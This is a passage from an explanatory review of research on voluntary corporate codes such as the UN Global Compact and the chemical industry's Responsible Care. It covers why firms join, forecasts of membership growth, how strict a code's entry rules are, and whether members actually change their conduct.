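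In the simple correlations, oil, gas and mining companies were slightly less likely than others to be members. They were also much smaller on average, and the positive effect of being an extractive firm became clear only after she adjusted for both size and peer adoption. Her data therefore support the view that extractive firms had an extra reason to join early, but not that mining companies in general were quick to sign.

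Trade with the EU mattered only for the latest joiners. De Paula Cidade Miranda suggests that large members had begun to press their foreign suppliers to sign, which would be customer pressure rather than imitation. However, this variable may contain an error. She describes it as a yes-or-no measure with an average of 0.11, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.32, but she reports 0.47 in her tables.

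De Paula Cidade Miranda found that peer adoption mattered less to firms' decisions to join the Compact as time went on. She had expected the opposite. A well-known theory by the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, based on American cities' adoption of civil service reforms, holds that early adopters want the practical benefits of a new practice and late adopters mainly want to look legitimate, which implies that peers should matter more over time. She offers two explanations for her result. Uncertainty about the Compact was greatest at the start, so each new member may have reassured other firms more. The early joiners may also have been a small circle of global companies that watched each other closely.

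A simpler explanation is that she used the 2009 shares for every period. A firm that decided in 2001 could not have copied companies that joined in 2006, yet those companies count towards its peer share. The early joiners are also counted in that share. If some countries had more enthusiastic firms from the beginning, they would have both many early joiners and a high share in 2009, so the two would be strongly related even without imitation. Her results therefore cannot show whether imitation was stronger in the early or later years.

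The two-stage theory also fits some other evidence poorly. De Paula Cidade Miranda cites a study by Arevalo and colleagues in which early Spanish members of the Compact mainly wanted a better image, and only later members showed an interest in economic gains. That is close to the opposite of what Tolbert and Zucker described. The UN was famous before the Compact existed, so even early members could expect some credit for joining, whereas a less familiar organisation would first have to build a reputation.

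Her full model identified 49% of the earliest joiners but only 12% of the latest. In the traits she measured, late joiners evidently resembled the firms that never joined more than early joiners did. Part of the gap may again come from her use of 2009 data for decisions firms had made years earlier.

Altura and colleagues studied supply-chain codes over the period 2006 to 2015 and proposed that the causes of adoption change as a practice spreads. They found that labour institutions in a firm's home country mattered from the start, while investors and brand risk became important only later. Unlike earlier researchers, they found no significant effect of pressure from NGOs.

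They conclude that a market for corporate responsibility can develop, but only after other institutions have created it. This is plausible, since unions and labour laws may make decent conditions a normal expectation, and investors can then start to penalise companies that fall short. But well-known clothing brands adopted supply-chain codes in the early 1990s, so a study that begins in 2006 misses the real start. Supply-chain codes also differ from the Global Compact because companies adopt them mainly to set rules for other firms.

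The two studies' findings are more consistent than their uses of "early" and "late" suggest. The period Altura and colleagues cover begins in the middle of the one de Paula Cidade Miranda covers. In her full models, stricter labour regulation at home predicted joining in 2004–2007 and 2008–2010, but not in 2000–2003. Both studies also found that some commercial pressure appeared late, from investors in one case and perhaps from European customers in the other. Either result could have arisen without firms copying each other.

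### The S-shaped curve

Many new practices spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as few potential adopters remain. A graph of the total number of adopters over time looks like a stretched S. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function, which Pierre François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century to describe population growth. Logistic regression uses the same function, but to estimate one firm's chance of joining rather than the total over time.

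The curve starts from an assumption about growth:

d*N*/d*t* = *r*₀*N*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of members, *K* is the ceiling, and *r*₀ is the growth rate when there are very few members. The term *r*₀*N* makes growth proportional to the existing membership, and the bracket slows it down as membership approaches the ceiling. Solving the equation gives

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀*K* / [(*K* − *N*₀)*e*^(−*r*₀*t*) + *N*₀]

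where *N*₀ is the number of members at the start. The number added each year is highest when membership reaches half the ceiling.

Podrecca, Sartor and Nassimbeni (2022), in *United Nations Global Compact: Where are we going?*, fitted this curve to participants that joined between 2000 and 2018. Because the curve never quite reaches its ceiling, they defined a "feasible" saturation level at 95% of it. At the end of 2018 the Compact had 12,121 active participants in 159 countries. This was 46.6% of the feasible level, which implies a level of about 26,000 participants. They expected the Compact to reach it in 2033.

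They forecast 9,047 participants in developed countries by 2027 and 16,454 in developing countries by 2035, up from nearly equal numbers in 2018. They suggest that a firm in a country with weak regulation has more to gain by signalling good conduct to foreign customers. This resembles Berliner and Prakash's argument about ISO 14001, but the forecast does not test the explanation, because the curve includes no data on regulation or customers.

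The curve explained more than 99% of the variation in the totals, but many curves would fit a running total closely because it changes smoothly. The estimate of the ceiling is particularly uncertain because membership had not yet reached the halfway point. Before then, a curve with a ceiling of 27,000 can look much like one with a ceiling of 40,000.

An S-shape does not show that firms imitate each other either, although the formula makes growth depend on the number of existing members. Suppose the benefit of joining a code is $1,000 in the first year and rises by $1,000 each year. Among 100 firms, joining costs $1,000 for five of them, $2,000 for 20, $3,000 for 50, $4,000 for 20 and $5,000 for the last five. If each firm joins once the benefit covers its cost, total membership over the five years is 5, 25, 75, 95 and 100, which is an S-shaped curve even though no firm paid attention to another.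 Early and late joiners also differ in this example, but only because joining costs some firms less.

So far the Global Compact has grown faster than forecast. Podrecca and colleagues' figures imply about 20,000 participants at the end of 2024, 21,000 a year later and 22,000 at the end of 2026. The UN Global Compact (2024) counted more than 20,000 companies in its year-end message, which was close to the forecast. But its strategy for 2026–2030 gives over 23,000 companies, and in November 2026 the organization reported more than 25,000 participants of all kinds. That is within about 4% of the level forecast for 2033.

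The comparison is rough because Podrecca and colleagues call the 12,121 members "companies" in one place and "organisations" in another, so it is unclear which later count to use. On either count, membership has grown by an average of at least 1,500 a year since 2018, which is about the curve's maximum rate. The slowdown expected from around 2020 has not appeared.

Their model omits outside events, as they acknowledge, and events like the S&P index could have raised the ceiling. Their data also appear to consist of current members sorted by the date they joined. If so, the curve omits firms that joined and later left and therefore understates early membership, though early joiners' lower rate of leaving limits the distortion. The latest total may also fall in January 2027, when the UN Global Compact is due to delist participants whose reports are still overdue.

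## How much a code demands, and who still joins

If firms join a code when the benefit outweighs the burden, organisers can attract more firms by requiring less. But a firm gets little credit for joining a code that requires almost nothing, so easier terms can also shrink the benefit.

### Membership as a club good

Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue in *Green Clubs* that some customers, lenders, regulators and campaigners would reward a firm that does more for the environment than the law requires, but can't tell which firms do. They may not believe a firm's own announcement, because the firm can quietly change its policy later. A single firm can't change a code's rules as easily, so membership can be a more credible signal.

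Economists call the use of a code's name a club good, because only members can use it and one member's use leaves no less for the others. The name's value depends on what outsiders think membership requires. Organisers influence that through the standards they set and how they deal with firms that join and then ignore those standards. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies for such shirking: outside audits, published information and penalties.

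Stricter standards should improve members' reputation, but they also cost more to meet, so fewer firms may join. Outsiders may never hear of a code with few members. However, a code that every firm had joined would not help anyone pick out the better firms.

### A worked example

Suppose membership gives a firm a reputation worth *R*, and meeting the standards costs *c*. A member that shirks avoids this cost, but is caught with probability *p* and then loses *F*. A firm therefore gains *R* − *c* by complying, *R* − *pF* on average by shirking, and 0 by staying out.

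The table applies this to a low-cost firm (*c* = 3) and a high-cost firm (*c* = 8). The penalty *F* is 20 throughout.

| Reputation and detection | Shirking pays | Complying pays the low-cost firm | Complying pays the high-cost firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 5, *p* = 0.1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | Both join and shirk |
| *R* = 5, *p* = 0.5 | −5 | 2 | −3 | Low-cost firm complies, high-cost firm stays out |
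| *R* = 9, *p* = 0.5 | −1 | 6 | 1 | Both join and comply |

With weak checks, every firm joins and none complies. With better checks, the high-cost firm no longer joins. If outsiders then notice that members comply, and the value of membership rises to 9, the high-cost firm joins and complies too. Tougher enforcement can therefore reduce a code's membership at first and increase it later.

With modestly better checks (*p* = 0.2), shirking yields a payoff of 1, so the low-cost firm complies while the high-cost firm joins and shirks.

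These results depend heavily on four assumptions:

- **Outsiders respond strongly to better conduct.** If *R* rose only to 7, the high-cost firm would still stay out.
- **Outsiders don't see through a weak code.** In the first row, membership is worth 5 even though both members shirk. If outsiders found out and *R* fell to 1, neither firm would join.
- **The penalty is much larger than the benefit of membership.** If a shirker could lose only its reputation as a member, *F* would be about 5. Even with *p* at 0.5, shirking would pay 2.5, and both firms would join and shirk. This is closer to the position of the Global Compact, which can do little more than delist a member.
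- **Only members get the benefit.** If outsiders gave non-members the same credit, no firm would gain by paying the cost of joining.

The last assumption fails for some real codes. Green (2015) points out in *The strength of weakness* that some climate clubs have no clear line between members and non-members. The chemical industry's code had a clear membership, but its members were no better protected than other firms when a competitor had an accident.

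Some evidence supports including detection and penalties in the model. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

### Harder entry, fewer members

Most research compares firms deciding whether to join the same code, so it can't show how a code's design affects their decisions. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) instead compares voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These programmes are national, but their demands vary much more than those of most international codes.

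| Programme | What a firm did to join | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991–1995) | Wrote a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of 17 toxic chemicals by any amount | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track (from 2000) | Completed a 22-page application, showed a clean legal record and an independently assessed environmental management system, and made four new commitments | Recognition, fewer routine inspections, less paperwork | About 550 |
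| Project XL (1995–2002) | Negotiated an agreement with the EPA, state officials and local groups | Exemptions from particular regulations | About 50 |

Membership fell as entry became harder, even though the rewards grew. President Clinton said the EPA would complete 50 Project XL agreements in the first year, but it took five years. The average agreement took 26 months, and a study of 11 early projects put the average cost to the company at about $350,000. Even so, Intel's agreement spared one factory 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and is estimated to have saved the company several million dollars. Performance Track offered relief worth much less, about $1,350 a year per site by the EPA's estimate.

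Coglianese and Nash think the reason is political. If the EPA exempts a company from a rule and the company then causes a disaster, Congress and environmental groups would blame the EPA. Officials protect themselves by screening firms more carefully when the reward is larger, and for most firms the extra effort outweighs the reward. Coglianese and Nash found the same pattern when they scored 29 EPA programmes for entry requirements and benefits.

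The three membership totals are not uptake rates, because the programmes had different aims and different pools of eligible firms. The EPA also recruited hard for 33/50, inviting about 8,000 companies, but only about one in six joined, even though the programme required little more than a letter. Of the first 600 companies invited, the largest polluters, 328 joined (about 55%), compared with about 13% of the smaller companies invited later.

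A code with strict requirements can still attract many members. About ten times as many American sites had ISO 14001 certificates as belonged to Performance Track, although the requirements were similar and ISO 14001 offered no regulatory relief. Pressure from large customers, such as the carmakers that told their suppliers to get certified, may explain much of the gap.

### Which firms choose the harder code?

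Perez-Batres, Doh and colleagues (2012), in *Stakeholder Pressures as Determinants of CSR Strategic Choice*, tested whether the pressures that lead firms to adopt easy codes differ from those that lead them to adopt demanding ones. They treated the Global Compact as a mostly symbolic code and the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) as a substantive one, because the GRI has detailed reporting guidelines. This classification was their own judgement, and they did not measure whether GRI users behaved better.

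The study's sample had 1,145 large American companies and 3,683 yearly observations. The researchers used data from 2001–2005, including scores from KLD, a company that rates firms' social and environmental records, to predict membership one year later. They also adjusted for whether each firm was already a member. The table converts some of their coefficients to odds ratios.

| Difference between firms | Global Compact | GRI |
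|---|---|---|
| One more KLD report on the firm | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| One step up a three-step scale of industry pollution | 0.8 (not significant) | 2.5 |
| Cash flow one percentage point higher relative to share price | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| Praise for community relations, 0.1 higher | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Criticism of community relations, 0.1 higher | 1.6 | 1.0 (not significant) |

Perez-Batres and colleagues found that praise for community relations predicted joining both the Compact and the GRI. Only one type of criticism predicted joining either code, and it predicted joining the Compact. These results did not support their prediction that praised firms would choose the Compact, since they only had to keep up a good image, and that criticized firms would choose the GRI.

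Their results for pollution and cash fit the club model better. A heavy polluter such as a steel mill may need to join a demanding code before anyone believes its promises, and a firm with spare cash can more easily afford to. Kayser and colleagues did link pollution to joining the Compact, perhaps because their measure of pollution also rose with a company's sales.

Only about 1% of the study's yearly observations, or roughly 45, were of Compact members, so it could easily have missed a real effect on joining the Compact. The number of KLD reports is meant to measure outside scrutiny, but it may mainly reflect how many years KLD had covered the firm, which depends on the stock indexes the firm belonged to. The cash measure averaged 13% with a standard deviation of 243, so a few extreme values may have produced the result for spare cash. The article's discussion also links spare cash to both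 codes, although its figures show no link with the Compact.

### A test in a new technology: nanomaterials

In the 2000s, Britain and the United States tried voluntary schemes for nanomaterials, which are materials engineered at a scale of roughly 100 billionths of a metre or less. Regulators did not know which of these materials companies were already selling or whether they were dangerous. The two governments asked firms for information rather than better conduct. The schemes were also national, so they are only a partial guide to international codes.

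Britain's scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities. The American scheme opened in January 2008 with two levels. At the basic level, a firm sent the EPA whatever information it already had about its materials. At the in-depth level, it helped plan and pay for new safety tests.

To recruit participants, the EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and presented the scheme at over 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had taken part at the basic level by the July 2008 deadline, and 29 by early December. Only four companies had agreed to take part at the in-depth level. Participants included large companies such as BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, as well as small specialist firms.

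The exact uptake is unknown because nobody had a full list of eligible firms. Even if all 29 participants were among the 150 companies that the EPA contacted, uptake in that group was at most 19% at the basic level and 3% at the in-depth level. The EPA also compared the submissions with two public databases and estimated that firms had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate may be too high, because the databases included foreign products that firms might not have sold in the United States.

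The gap between 29 and four is useful evidence of how strictness affects participation, because the same agency offered both levels to the same industry in the same year. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA had not yet worked out the details of the testing. But even at the basic level, very few submissions included toxicity studies, and the EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

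Club theory suggests that uptake was low partly because participants got little public credit and risked revealing trade secrets or drawing attention to a hazard. Staying out carried little immediate risk. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, criticised the EPA for running an open-ended scheme without preparing mandatory rules as a backstop.

Unclear guidance may have contributed to the low participation. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that a British advisory committee wanted clearer guidance so that more firms would take part. The scheme had received nine submissions by then. The government planned to revise the guidance, but only two more submissions arrived before the scheme closed a year later.

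Other governments moved toward mandatory reporting. By February 2009, France had proposed it, California had begun to require data on carbon nanotubes, and Canada was preparing a similar order (Denison 2009, *Nano reporting goes mandatory*). France's rules took effect in 2013. In the first six months, more than 930 companies and other bodies submitted over 3,400 statements, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *France Assesses Mandatory Reporting of Nanomaterials*.

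The French total is not directly comparable with the British and American ones because it came several years later, when the industry had had time to grow, and because the French rules covered distributors and anyone handling as little as 100 grams a year. But the difference is so large that the legal duty to report probably explains much of it. Even with that duty, ANSES, France's agency for health and safety, judged the reporting inadequate, though it counted 52,000 reports from 2013 to 2017.

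### Should a code start easy and get stricter?

A code with many members can achieve more than a strict one with few. If 1,000 firms each cut their pollution by one tonne, the total is 1,000 tonnes, twice as much as 50 firms cutting ten tonnes each. But if only 300 of the 1,000 keep their promise, the total falls to 300 tonnes, less than the stricter code's 500. Organisers therefore need to know how many members will comply as well as how many will join.

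One compromise is to offer several levels, as the green building rating scheme LEED does with its Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum grades. Each firm can then choose the level that suits it. Organisers still have to persuade firms to choose the upper levels, which the EPA could not do for nanomaterials.

Another compromise is to start with modest demands and raise them later. Codes do change after launch. The G7's reporting framework for AI developers, for instance, is now in version 2.0. An easy start helps a code become well known and gives members time to learn what good practice involves, which was Ruggie's argument for the Compact. Members may also stay when the demands rise, because leaving publicly would embarrass them.

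However, firms may expect this. Suppose a firm gains 2 in the first year of an easy code, and the organisers then tighten the rules so that it loses 3 by staying for the second year. If it would lose 4 from the bad publicity of leaving, it will stay, but it will have lost 1 over the two years. A firm that expected this would not have joined. Potoski and Prakash suggest that organisers can reassure firms by making the rules hard to change. ISO, the body behind ISO 14001, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that helped to develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members. Those members are national standards bodies, not certified firms.

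The same safeguard can stop a code from improving. If firms vote on the rules and a change needs three-quarters of the votes, 26 members out of 100 can block it. An easy code is also likely to attract firms that want it to stay easy. In the worked example, both firms earn 3 by shirking when checks are weak. Stronger checks would reduce the low-cost firm's gain to 2 and the high-cost firm's to 0, so both would vote against them. If the low-cost firm expected the value of membership to rise to 9 under stronger checks, it would vote for them because it would earn 6. The high-cost firm would still object because it would earn only 1.

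Early members sometimes fail to block stricter rules. After environmental groups set up the Forest Stewardship Council, the American forest products industry created a rival code, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Campaigners attacked it as too weak, and the industry association made it stricter, though not strict enough to satisfy them. The association also required its members to take part, so a company that wanted to quit the code over the new rules would also have had to give up the association's other services.

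The Global Compact kept growing after its reporting rules became stricter, which suggests that a code can add paperwork without driving most firms away. This growth is weaker evidence that members would accept inspections.

Members that want tougher rules can also form a stricter group. *Club-in-the-club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues) models organisations that need every member's agreement to reform, and identifies when some members will carry out a threat to form an inner organisation. It finds that majority voting prevents these inner organisations from emerging. In a voluntary code, a stricter inner group would avoid other members' vetoes, but the firms left outside might lose some of the reputation they shared with the better members.

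## Joining without changing conduct

A firm can sign a code without changing its conduct. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, or decoupling, because the firm has separated its promise from its practice. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe firms adopting the outward form of a standard without making the changes it requires, whether through deliberate deception or naivety.

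Some firms fail to improve for more excusable reasons. A clothing company that promises to avoid forced labour may need several years to trace all its cotton. Another may pay for factory inspections and learn nothing, because managers coach the workers beforehand.

| | Spends money or staff on the change | Conduct after one year | Conduct after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic adoption | No | Unchanged | Unchanged |
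| Slow implementation | Yes | Little changed | Better |
| Honest failure | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Researchers cannot tell from emissions figures and accident counts whether a firm never tried to comply or tried and failed. To find out, they need budgets, staffing records or interviews, which the large statistical studies lack. When these studies describe adoption as symbolic, that is usually an inference from a lack of improvement. A code's organisers need to know why a firm isn't complying, because inspections may get it to make an effort, but if it doesn't know how to comply, it needs training.

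### Who joins and what joining does

Suppose members of a code each emit 150 tonnes of a pollutant before joining and 130 tonnes three years later, while similar non-members go from 100 tonnes to 90. Members pollute more at both points because heavier polluters joined, which is a selection effect. They also cut 20 tonnes while non-members cut 10, and the extra 10 tonnes may be a treatment effect, meaning a change caused by joining. Comparing only the later figures would miss this extra cut.

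Selection can also make a code look more effective than it is. If a company joins just after deciding to replace an old, dirty factory, its emissions will fall whether or not the code has any influence.

Some codes are meant to include poor performers. Georg Kell, then head of the Global Compact, explained in 2010 that it had deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that organisations with serious problems could join and learn from others. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, quote him as a defender of the idea that norms and learning can change members without enforcement. On that view, a code with many poor performers has failed only if those firms do not improve.

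Researchers have several ways to separate selection from treatment. They can compare each firm with itself before and after joining, or match each member with non-members of similar size and industry. They can also look for an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its conduct. Each method depends on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data.

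### Responsible Care: who joined

The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, is useful for studying conduct because American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. The industry created the code in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

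The code, which came with membership of the trade association, contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much to cut and how, so in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

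King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. As in Barnett and King's data, members tended to be larger, to specialise more in chemicals and to operate in dirtier branches of the industry. They also polluted more than other firms in the same branch.

Better-known companies were also more likely to be members in 1990, even after adjusting for size. King and Lenox measured recognition by asking business students whether they recognised each company's name or brands. This is better evidence that fame matters than the Global Reporting Initiative studies offer, but recognition did not predict which firms joined over the next six years.

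### Did members clean up?

To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions in a given year from its number of workers and its industry. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the prediction, on a standardised scale. A firm counted as improving if its plants' average score fell.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014), or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox describe the support for slower improvement as weak. They conclude more firmly that they found no sign of members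 improving faster.

They also looked at whether the whole industry changed after the code began. From 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, with their annual rate of reduction rising by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two points.

One explanation is that Responsible Care led mainly the firms outside it to clean up, perhaps by turning campaigners' attention to them. Non-members could also have copied methods that members shared. A comparison of members with non-members would miss any benefit that reached both groups. But the new public data on toxic emissions may have pushed companies to clean up even without the code. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse in the comparison.

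*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tested the result again on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It drew its instrumental variables from a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. This method is valid only if what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution elsewhere.

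They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out nearly four years of progress. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found no average difference in most versions of the model and a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution intensity in a few. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither paper found that members as a group became cleaner.

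### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for selection, however, they estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

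The correction is very large. It implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at other plants. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller estimate is easier to believe, and a reduction of that size would still be useful.

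Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code worked better for safety because safety was cheaper to improve. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, auditing their plants and correcting mistakes, and doing so saves money on insurance and legal claims. To cut pollution, a firm often has to redesign its production process or buy expensive equipment, and it may gain little because the law did not restrict many of the chemicals.

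A member can therefore genuinely carry out one part of a code and ignore another. A study that measures only pollution would classify such a firm as a symbolic adopter.

### Do outside checks help?

The trade association made outside certification mandatory in 2005. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado in which members began to pollute less than non-members once the checks were in place. The club model predicts this, since outside checks make shirking riskier.

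Nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*. The trade association reports that its members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017 and that their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. It gives no figures for non-members, so neither change can be attributed to the code.

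Audits do not always change conduct. Berliner and Prakash list studies in which firms certified to ISO 14001 polluted less or obeyed the law better, but also a study of British sites that found no improvement in compliance.

An audit may matter more if someone can act on its findings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from NGOs or the threat of government regulation. Few codes have such powers. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) cites a count in which only 13% of initiatives run jointly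 by public bodies and companies could monitor their members, and 8% could enforce their rules.

### Cheap and costly changes in the Global Compact

Berliner and Prakash tested whether companies in the Global Compact make the easy changes and avoid the hard ones. They followed 2,950 listed American firms from 2000 to 2010, using yearly lists of each firm's "strengths" and "concerns" from the ratings company KLD.

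| | Strengths, usually cheap to gain | Concerns, usually costly to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A recycling programme; acknowledging the firm's effects on the climate | Hazardous waste; substantial emissions |
| Human rights | A written policy; openness about foreign suppliers | A labour controversy in the supply chain; operations in Burma |

The division is rough, since a company can spend heavily on clean energy and earn only one strength. But earlier research found that KLD's environmental concerns, unlike its strengths, were associated with firms' actual pollution and legal compliance.

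Companies that later joined the Compact already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. After joining, they gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members did over the same years. The extra strengths fit Bernhagen and Mitchell's finding that members more often have a human rights policy, one of the easier things for a company to adopt.

Members still gained more of both when Berliner and Prakash matched each one with five non-members of similar size and profit. When they used the share of other firms in the industry that had joined as an instrumental variable, the estimated effect on concerns became about five times as large. That increase calls for caution, because a scandal could lead many firms in an industry to join and also earn them bad ratings. The instrument would then be linked to a firm's conduct other than through its membership.

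In a different model designed for count data, joining had no detectable effect on strengths and raised concerns by about 18%, a result significant only at the 10% level. All these estimates depend on just 42 members.

Closer scrutiny of members could also explain the extra concerns. Berliner and Prakash found no evidence that raters examined members more closely for concerns, but they tested this with a model that could not compare each firm with itself over time.

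They interpret their results as strategic shirking, in which members take cheap steps to look responsible and avoid costly ones. Shirking explains why concerns didn't fall, but it doesn't by itself explain why they rose. King and Lenox suggest that membership lets a firm relax because it works like insurance against criticism. Alternatively, a company that expects a lawsuit or a damaging news report may join beforehand. The evidence that joining failed to reduce serious problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

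The sample included only listed companies, so it could not show whether ownership matters. *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020) compared listed and private firms that joined the Compact, using media reports of environmental, social and governance incidents. Private firms had fewer incidents after joining, but listed firms did not. Li and Wu attribute this to conflict between shareholders, who pay for better conduct, and the workers and communities who benefit from it. Reporters tend to follow listed companies more closely, so they may have missed some improvements or failures at private firms.

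### Answering complaints

Thrall wanted a test that fell between adopting a written policy, which is quick, and improving conditions at suppliers, which may take years. He examined whether companies respond publicly to accusations of abuse, a choice they can make quickly and that carries some risk.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO, asks companies to respond to complaints they have not yet answered and publishes any reply. Thrall studied 1,515 of these requests, sent to companies on the Forbes Global 2000 list between 2004 and 2018. Members of the Compact replied to about 88% of them, and non-members to 67%. When he compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for other traits, a company was still 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply as a member than as a non-member (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 24.0).

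To check whether members had faced complaints that were easier to answer, Thrall looked at 81 complaints that each named at least four companies. Members were about 22 percentage points more likely than non-members to reply to the same complaint. For example, when Doctors Without Borders complained about access to medicine, ten of the 11 members replied but only two of the five non-members did. This comparison holds the complaint constant but not the companies' attitudes, and Thrall does not claim that his main estimates are causal. He also used membership among firms in the same country and industry as instrumental variables and again found that members replied more often, but that method has much the same weakness as Berliner and Prakash's.

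A reply can be costly. In 2013 the South Korean company Daewoo International acknowledged using cotton from Uzbekistan, where the harvest relied on forced labour, and its share price fell over the next two weeks. A reply can also lead to action. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany answered that it would keep importing gems from Burma because the law allowed it. NGOs protested, and two days later the company said it would stop.

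Thrall thinks members reply to complaints more often because the UN's name makes the company look more legitimate and reduces the damage from a complaint. The shipping company Maersk ignored a request in 2007, joined the Compact in 2009, and replied in 2010 to a complaint about violence against dockworkers in Mumbai. Its reply mentioned its membership, which had little to do with the violence.

He argues that bluewashing would produce the opposite pattern, with members less willing to answer. That is not obvious, because a company that wanted to use the UN's name as cover might be eager to reply and mention its membership. Some replies deny the complaint, and others apologise without offering a remedy, so a higher reply rate is evidence of greater openness but only weak evidence of better conduct. It is also compatible with Berliner and Prakash's results, since a company can answer more complaints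 without changing the conduct that prompts them.

### Can an empty promise become a real one?

A company that signs a code for show may later start to do what it promised. Its reporting staff may discover problems, new employees may take the commitment seriously, and critics can quote the chief executive's letter back at it. Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn proposed a version of this idea, in which firms can adopt a practice ceremonially while outsiders see little of what they do, then adopt it in substance as transparency increases.

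Barrese, Phillips and Shoaf (2020), in *Why do U.S. public companies continue to join the UN global compact*, tested this idea on American companies in the Compact. Their results supported it, and they stress that companies must learn how to carry out their commitments. If they are right, a study that ends a few years after a company joins could mistake slow implementation for symbolic adoption.

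Delisting can produce the same pattern even if no company changes its conduct. Suppose 100 companies join, 30 of them sincere and 70 not. If 40 of the insincere ones stop reporting and are delisted, the sincere share of members rises from 30% to 50%. A researcher therefore has to follow the same companies from the day they join, including those that leave, and measure their conduct rather than the quality of their reports.

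### Which traits predict signing but not doing?

King and Lenox used the same traits to predict both membership and later improvement, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The improvement results cover all chemical firms, not just members.

| Trait | More likely to be a member in 1990? | Faster improvement in relative emissions, 1990–1996? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known name | Yes | No clear link |
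| Specialised in chemicals | Yes | No clear link |
| Works in a dirtier branch | Yes | No clear link |
| Dirtier than others in its branch | Yes | Yes |
| More employees | Yes | Only when comparing each firm with itself |

Being well known, specialised or in a polluting industry therefore predicted that a firm would sign, but not that it would improve its conduct. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry did improve faster, but part of that may be chance. A plant that has an accidental leak one year will usually pollute less the next, even if nobody changes anything.

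Size is a better candidate for a trait that predicts both joining and cutting emissions. Larger firms were more likely to join, and they cut their total emissions faster in every version of the model, perhaps because pollution equipment costs less per unit at a large scale. They did so whether or not they were members, so this does not show that joining had more effect on large firms.

The clearest warning sign that a company will join the Global Compact without changing its conduct is a record of controversies. American companies with more controversies were more likely to join, and they then accumulated still more. If Li and Wu are right, a stock exchange listing is another warning sign.

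Kayser and colleagues linked experience with reporting to joining the Compact. They also cite Delmas and Keller's 2005 study of WasteWise, an American government programme to reduce waste, which found that companies were more likely to join and then fail to submit their reports if they lacked such experience, joined late, or had senior managers who did not support the programme. But submitting reports is weak evidence of good conduct, since a company can be good at reporting without being good at reducing waste.

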